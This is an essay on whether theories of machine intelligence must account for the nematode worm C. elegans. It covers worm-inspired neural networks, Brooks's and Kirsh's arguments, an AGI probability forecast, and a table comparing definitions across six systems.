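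effective time constant = τ / (1 + τ*f*)

A neuron with a τ of one second has a response timescale of one second when it receives no input. When *f* rises to 4 per second, the response timescale falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 seconds.

The figure of 19 neurons covers only the control section. Before the camera images reach it, a conventional image-processing network reduces them to 32 features. The sparse layers and variable timing came from the worm, but the system learned to find the edge of a road when the engineers trained all of it on driving.

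The worm contributes even less to an image classifier that Liu and colleagues describe. Its developers started from a circuit of 22 neurons and 21 synapses that they believed worms use to learn to avoid harmful bacteria. To find the circuit, they compared trained and untrained worms and identified 338 genes whose activity had changed. The measurements came from whole worms, so they estimated each neuron's involvement by adding up the changes, weighted by how active each gene normally is in that neuron. This method identifies candidate neurons but doesn't show that they cause the learning. The developers then arranged standard image-processing components in a similar pattern. The classifier did better than conventional ones on four sets of images, but its components and what it learned about pictures didn't come from worms.

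Elegans-AI, another image classifier, is a more direct test of the wiring because its developers also tried it with randomly rewired connections. The original connectome did better, contrary to what Nichele often found. But the comparison is hard to rely on, because the reported accuracy on two standard collections of small photographs was 99.99%, or about one mistake in 10,000 test images. More than one of those images is mislabeled, so even a perfect classifier should have scored lower.

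In 2026, worm-inspired networks are mainly of interest for specialised tasks where a small network is an advantage. Their successes are good evidence that sparse wiring and flexible timing can be useful, but poor evidence about the worm's own intelligence, since a network's layout can be based on an animal's while all its skill comes from another source.

Researchers at Harvard found a way to separate the two contributions by attaching a trained program to a living worm. Harvard MCB's *AI Agents Help Worms Find Food by Integrating with Their Nervous Systems* describes how the program tracked the worm through a camera and switched selected neurons on or off with light. After training on a few hours of data, it could steer worms to chosen targets. The researchers then added paper obstacles without giving the program any information about them, and the worms still found their way round. When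 the program steered worms to a spot near food, they reached it and then left for the food.

The animal's contribution is clearer here than in the digital sphinx. The program supplied the direction, while the worm dealt with the obstacles and pursued the food. Neither task requires beliefs or a map, since following a smell and turning away from a barrier might be enough. But the worm did both with its own nervous system, without being trained to.

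## Whether a theory of machine intelligence must account for the worm

The Harvard researchers' program learned to steer worms to food without any theory of what makes a worm intelligent or unintelligent. AI researchers who only want to rank this year's systems may also be able to leave that question to biologists. But anyone who claims to say what intelligence is in any system needs to address an animal that learns, remembers and perhaps chooses.

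Some researchers have made a different and stronger claim, that engineers won't build advanced AI until they can match simple animals. This is a prediction about engineering, so unlike a definition, it can be proved wrong by events.

### A definition for every kind of system

Coelho Mollo sets out five requirements for a scientific notion of intelligence before proposing his four features of intelligent behaviour. Two of the requirements matter most for the worm. Species-neutrality means the notion must not favour one species from the start. People have often broken this rule by using as the test something only humans seemed able to do, such as understanding language or playing chess. Origin-neutrality requires the same standard for all systems, however they came about, whether by design or by evolution.

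He also requires that the notion not assume one kind of mechanism, that it explain things "cognition" and "rationality" don't already explain, and that it stay fairly close to how scientists use the word.

The most obvious use of origin-neutrality is to defend machines against the view that only living things can be intelligent. It also protects animals, because a researcher who measured everything else against present-day AI would violate it just as badly.

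A researcher who defines intelligence should justify including or excluding the worm, but a neutral definition can exclude it. Suppose she denies that the worm is intelligent because it can't solve unfamiliar problems. Her reason is neutral if she also denies that a delivery robot with the same limitation is intelligent. If she calls the robot intelligent anyway, because it runs on AI software, then the inability to solve unfamiliar problems isn't her real reason for excluding the worm.

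Thinking about the worm helps expose hidden assumptions about intelligence. Many intelligence tests use words and numbers, and Coelho Mollo points out that this leaves out any kind of intelligence that works without such symbols. The omission is easy to miss when considering only people and chatbots, because both can read the questions. A definition can also contain an unnoticed assumption about inherited skill. Whoever writes it may choose to give such skill full credit as intelligence, but should do so knowingly.

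Scientists often test theories on simple cases. A theory of chemical bonds that failed for hydrogen, the simplest element, would be in serious doubt even if it described proteins well. The worm is a different kind of test because people doubt that it is intelligent, while nobody doubts that hydrogen forms bonds. A definition of intelligence can therefore exclude the worm without failing, but it does fail if it gives no answer about the worm or gives one that nobody can defend.

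### A definition for one job

The opposing argument is that a definition should be judged by the purpose it was made for. A driving examiner's standard of competence doesn't need to cover horse riding. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to compare AI systems with a well-educated adult, and a company choosing a programming assistant would learn nothing more from their definition if it also covered worms.

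This is a good argument as long as people remember what the definition was for. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) shows how far such a definition can be from intelligence in general. The paper was an entry in an essay contest about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the organisers were interested in AI that could do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders interpreted this as at most $25 an hour. They accept that a machine as intelligent as a person would not qualify if it cost too much to run.

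That makes sense for predicting what will happen to the economy. It would be absurd as a definition of intelligence, because a scientist doesn't become less intelligent when her salary goes up. Nobody in the contest made this mistake, but it is easy to make in less obvious cases. Researchers design a test for comparing AI systems, people call it a measure of intelligence, and then somebody concludes that anything that can't take the test has no intelligence.

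A researcher who is only proposing a way to compare ten particular programs can therefore leave the worm out, but one who claims to say what intelligence is has to account for it.

### Do we need one definition?

Coelho Mollo thinks a shared notion of intelligence is worth having, but he accepts that research may find several notions with nothing to unite them. He admits he is tempted to drop the word altogether. Some philosophers have already reached a similar view about cognition and have developed it in two different ways.

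The first group thinks that "cognition" is too broad a heading to be worth defining. Biologists study fish without a definition that cleanly separates them from everything else, and they study viruses without agreeing on whether viruses are alive. Most research on cognition is likewise about particular abilities, such as memory or decision-making. The important question is whether an explanation of one ability also works elsewhere, which only experiments can show. For example, when a swarm of bees chooses a new nest site, the scouts that favour one site inhibit the scouts that favour another, and groups of neurons can settle on an option in much the same way. Discovering this did not require a definition of cognition. On this view, it is more useful to ask how the worm's memory for salt works, and whether other animals' memories work like that, than to ask whether the worm is cognitive.

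The second group wants a definition, but one that describes the experts' disagreement without trying to end it. It would sort cases into those that nearly all experts accept, such as human memory, those that nearly all reject, such as a stone, and those they dispute, such as plants. A good definition of this kind would also explain the disputes, for example by showing that people who disagree about plants mean different things by "representation". Students could then see what experts in the field do and don't know. The drawback, which supporters accept, is that a research council would still have to decide for itself whether to fund work on plant cognition.

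Both positions suit cognition better than intelligence. A biologist can stop using the word "cognition" and keep studying memory with hardly any loss. But people mostly use "intelligent" to compare things, as when they say that a crow is more intelligent than a pigeon, and a pluralist can reasonably ask what scale they have in mind. Pluralists still have to think about the worm, but anyone who asks them whether it is intelligent needs to say by which definition and for what purpose.

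Pluralism can also become an excuse, because someone whose definition gives an embarrassing answer about the worm could always say she was using "intelligence" in a special sense. The best protection is to decide what the definition is for before checking what it implies about the worm, and then to draw only conclusions that fit that purpose.

In *Towards an interdisciplinary framework about intelligence*, Palanca-Castan, Sánchez Tajadura and Cofré (2021) prefer to keep the word "intelligence" to its strict sense. People now apply it to animals, plants, cars, cities and government agencies that collect secrets, and they think this causes confusion because the word always brings human abilities to mind. In the strict sense, they say, intelligence means knowing something with awareness, which fully happens only in human beings. For everything else they suggest the term "purposeful behavior".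 A system has it if it gathers and processes information from its surroundings and changes what it does to meet its goals, whether or not anyone has stated those goals.

They are right that the word leads people to make careless comparisons, but their case for the strict sense is weaker. It rests partly on the word's history, which they trace to a Latin term that medieval philosophers took to mean "to read inward". A word's history is a poor guide to what it should mean now. "Muscle", for example, comes from the Latin for "little mouse". The strict sense also makes intelligence depend on consciousness, so we would have to know whether an animal had experiences before we could say whether it was good at solving problems.

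"Purposeful behavior" describes the worm well, but it also seems to describe a thermostat, which measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off to meet a goal. Anyone who adopted the new term would then need another one for whatever separates the worm from the thermostat, and the old argument would start again.

### Brooks's argument from evolution

Even if no definition had to cover the worm, engineers might still have to learn from simple animals before they could build anything cleverer. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known argument for this in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). In outline, it runs as follows:

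1. Single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, but insects appeared only about 450 million years ago.
2. Humans have existed in something like their present form for about 2.5 million years, and they have been able to write for only about 5,000.
3. So evolution spent nearly all its time on perceiving a changing world and moving around in it.
4. Those must be the hard problems, and reasoning and language must be fairly simple once an animal has solved them.
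5. AI researchers should therefore start by building complete simple creatures, such as robot insects, and add abilities step by step.

On these dates, 87% of the history of life passed before insects appeared, and humans have existed for less than 0.1% of it. If the time evolution took to produce an ability measures how hard that ability is to build, a worm that can find food and escape danger already has most of what makes intelligence hard to build.

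But the time evolution took to produce reasoning may not show how hard each step was. Evolution wasn't directed toward reasoning, so other factors could have delayed it. Animals need oxygen, for instance, and there was very little of it for most of that time.

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, offers another explanation of the dates. People can pass on what they have learned through language, which spreads information much faster than genes do. This might explain why humans developed their higher mental skills in such a short time. If so, the short time doesn't mean that there was little to develop.

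On Kirsh's explanation, step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because the late arrival of reasoning is very weak evidence of how hard reasoning is. The explanation doesn't show that perception and movement are easy.

### Kirsh on what insects can't do

Most of Kirsh's essay is about a different part of Brooks's view, that nearly everything people do, like what insects do, works without concepts. Kirsh uses "concept" to mean an ability to recognise what different things have in common and to combine that idea freely with others. Someone with the concept "red" can see that an apple is red, and can also think about painting a white door red. Kirsh is sure that chimpanzees have concepts and that praying mantises don't.

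He agrees that an animal can do a surprising amount without them. He imagines an insect that lives on sugar and has cunning but slow predators. It has separate routines for feeding, wandering, stopping short and running away, and each one switches on when the insect detects the right cue. Some routines override others, so a looming object will stop the insect even if it was heading for food. The insect seems to choose between several goals, although it never predicts the results of its actions.

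Much of what the worm does fits this description, as does some of what people do. Kirsh's example is a jigsaw puzzle. A piece that fits now won't cause trouble later, so the player can concentrate on finding the next piece without planning ahead.

This method works only if the animal can sense enough, at that moment, to choose an action it won't regret. Kirsh lists several kinds of activity where that isn't so:

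- dealing with others, whose behaviour the animal has to predict
- preparing for something it can't yet sense
- following advice from someone who sees the situation from another position
- solving a problem before acting, such as how much paper will wrap a parcel
- creating something, such as a sentence or a piece of music, that nothing in the surroundings calls for.

For example, someone making tea for guests may need only good control of the hand to pour the water, but they have to work out beforehand how many cups to put on the tray.

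Kirsh also doubts that engineers could get from one kind of ability to the other by adding more routines. A robot that has learned to pick up cola cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny round surface may be unable to pick up a coffee cup, which has neither. The robot needs a more general description of both objects to recognize that they call for a similar grip. Otherwise, its designers will have to keep adding routines for new objects.

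Kirsh has a similar objection about wants. A simple creature looking in the refrigerator can let its strongest need decide, so it drinks if it is more thirsty than hungry. A person may skip a dull breakfast because a five-course lunch is coming. Kirsh thinks a system with many wants of this kind has to be able to represent them and weigh them against each other.

Of these two essays, I think Kirsh's makes the better case on the main point. Success with wandering and avoiding obstacles is poor evidence that the same method will lead to making tea. But his argument doesn't show that starting with simple creatures is bound to fail. Our own ancestors were simple animals, and evolution produced us by changing them a little at a time.

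### The worm in a forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the worm as evidence about AI in a different way. They listed ten things that would all have to happen for AI to be doing nearly all valuable work cheaply by 2043. They gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

That is a chance of 0.4%. The first number, 60%, is the probability that researchers invent the necessary algorithms. To support it, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described four tasks on which progress had disappointed people: walking, driving, reading medical scans and "being a worm". They wrote that the OpenWorm project had a map of all 302 neurons and had had more than a decade, but its simulated worms still couldn't crawl or eat. They concluded that something was missing "on the algorithm side".

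They said they didn't expect AGI to come from simulating brains, but argued that if researchers couldn't reproduce what even the tiniest brain does, they probably had a long way to go with larger ones.

Copying an animal and matching its abilities are different tasks. Engineers built railway engines that could outpull any horse, but they couldn't have built a working copy of a horse. Copying the worm requires measurements that biologists mostly don't have yet. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), nobody yet knows how much anatomical and molecular detail is enough to reproduce the worm's behaviour, although an ordinary home computer could easily run the simulation. The failure to copy the worm is therefore mainly evidence of missing measurements, and only weak evidence of missing algorithms.

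The worm also made little difference to the forecast. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had been certain that researchers would find the algorithms, the result would have risen from 0.4% to about 0.7%. The forecast is low mostly because of other steps, especially the 16% chance that running costs fall far enough.

### Mathematical proofs without a model of the worm

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. It was only the second to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which mathematicians use to study how fluids move, can break down. Mathematicians had sometimes made fluids behave abnormally by adding forces that weren't smooth, but the prize problem allows only smooth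 forces, as Quanta Magazine explains.

People built machines that could do advanced reasoning without having a complete working model of the worm, which refutes the claim that machines must match simple animals first. The difficulty of simulating worms also revealed little about what AI would soon be able to do.

This doesn't refute the forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were estimating how likely it was that cheap machines would be able to do nearly every job by 2043, including jobs that need a robot body. They expected great advances in AI before then, but said that even an AI that wrote respected scientific papers would not be enough to meet that standard.

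A better reply in defense of Brooks is that language models may have been able to skip the worm's stage only because our ancestors went through it. The models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and the people who wrote it had bodies, senses and a long line of simpler ancestors. This fits Kirsh's point about culture, since a model trained on books gets what people learned without repeating how they learned it. Reasoning may still have needed perception and movement in order to first appear, but that historical claim gives engineers no reason to start with a robot insect.

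The proof also reveals little about bodies, because a mathematician can work while sitting still. Kirsh's example of a useful household robot was one that could make a midnight snack, and a machine that can settle a question about fluids may still be unable to pour milk without spilling it. Coelho Mollo adds that we can judge how general or flexible a system's behaviour is only if we consider what its body allows it to do and what it needs. The worm has to use its body to cope with a wet, crowded world, and a mathematics problem can't test that ability.

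People supplied the model's electricity and maintained its computers, but that doesn't make its proof any worse. A system evidently doesn't need to keep itself alive to solve very hard problems. This doesn't address the view that only a living thing has goals of its own. It also doesn't settle Jaeger's claim that programs without needs will be limited to problems that others have defined, because mathematicians had defined this problem very precisely.

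### Six systems compared

The table applies the main definitions to six systems. The chess program, like Deep Blue, chooses its moves by fixed rules. The language-model agent is a current model that can use tools, work through a long task and keep notes. A question mark means the answer is uncertain. Many entries apply a definition to something its author never discussed.

| Definition | Thermostat | *E. coli* | Worm | Honeybee | Chess program | Language-model agent |
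|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four features, liberal view | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes |
| Four features, conservative view | No | No? | No? | Yes? | No | Yes? |
| Cognition as meeting one's own needs (Lyon) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Associative learning | No | No? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? |
| Cognition as using representations (Adams) | No | No | ? | Yes? | No? | ? |
| Mind as beliefs and desires (Carruthers) | No | No | No? | Yes | No? | ? |
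| Universal intelligence | Very low? | Low? | Low? | Medium? | Very low | High? |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency, on human tasks | 0 | 0 | About 0 | About 0? | 0 | Above 0 |
| Search efficiency, on a suitable task | Above 0? | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' human abilities | No score | No score | No score | No score | No score | Has a score |

The worm has needs of its own but probably falls below the conservative threshold for intelligence, while the language-model agent probably passes the threshold without having such needs. Coelho Mollo says that if cognition requires self-maintenance, a system could be intelligent without being cognitive. In that case cognition isn't a step towards intelligence, and it makes no sense to ask whether the worm or the agent is further along.

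The agent's entry for associative learning depends on whether the notes it keeps count as part of the agent. During a long task, it may notice that a certain warning always comes before a crash, and save its work the next time the warning appears. The underlying model hasn't changed, and the lesson is only in the notes. If they count, the agent has learned something that lasts. Coelho Mollo points out that living things also store information in their surroundings, so it would be unfair to exclude the notes just because the agent is a machine.

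The chess program and the machine that opens a lock with ten dials both do extremely well on search efficiency and badly on almost everything else. Giving the chess program the ability to learn wouldn't change this much. Palanca-Castan and colleagues describe how AlphaZero taught itself Go from little more than the rules and found new strategies, but couldn't apply what it had learned to anything else.

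Associative learning is the only row in the table that clearly separates *E. coli* from the worm. If someone produced convincing evidence that bacteria learn by association, the two would look nearly the same in the table. That would be partly because a plain "yes" hides differences of degree, such as how long each can remember.

The thermostat is a difficult case for the liberal view because it has a goal, in Coelho Mollo's undemanding sense, but does only one thing and never learns. A liberal has to decide whether one of the four features is enough for a tiny amount of intelligence. If it is, we learn very little about the worm from being told that it has some intelligence.

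The honeybee does well on most of the definitions and badly only on the two that use human tasks. Anyone confident that bees have at least a little intelligence should conclude that those two are useful for comparing machines with people but not for deciding which animals are intelligent.
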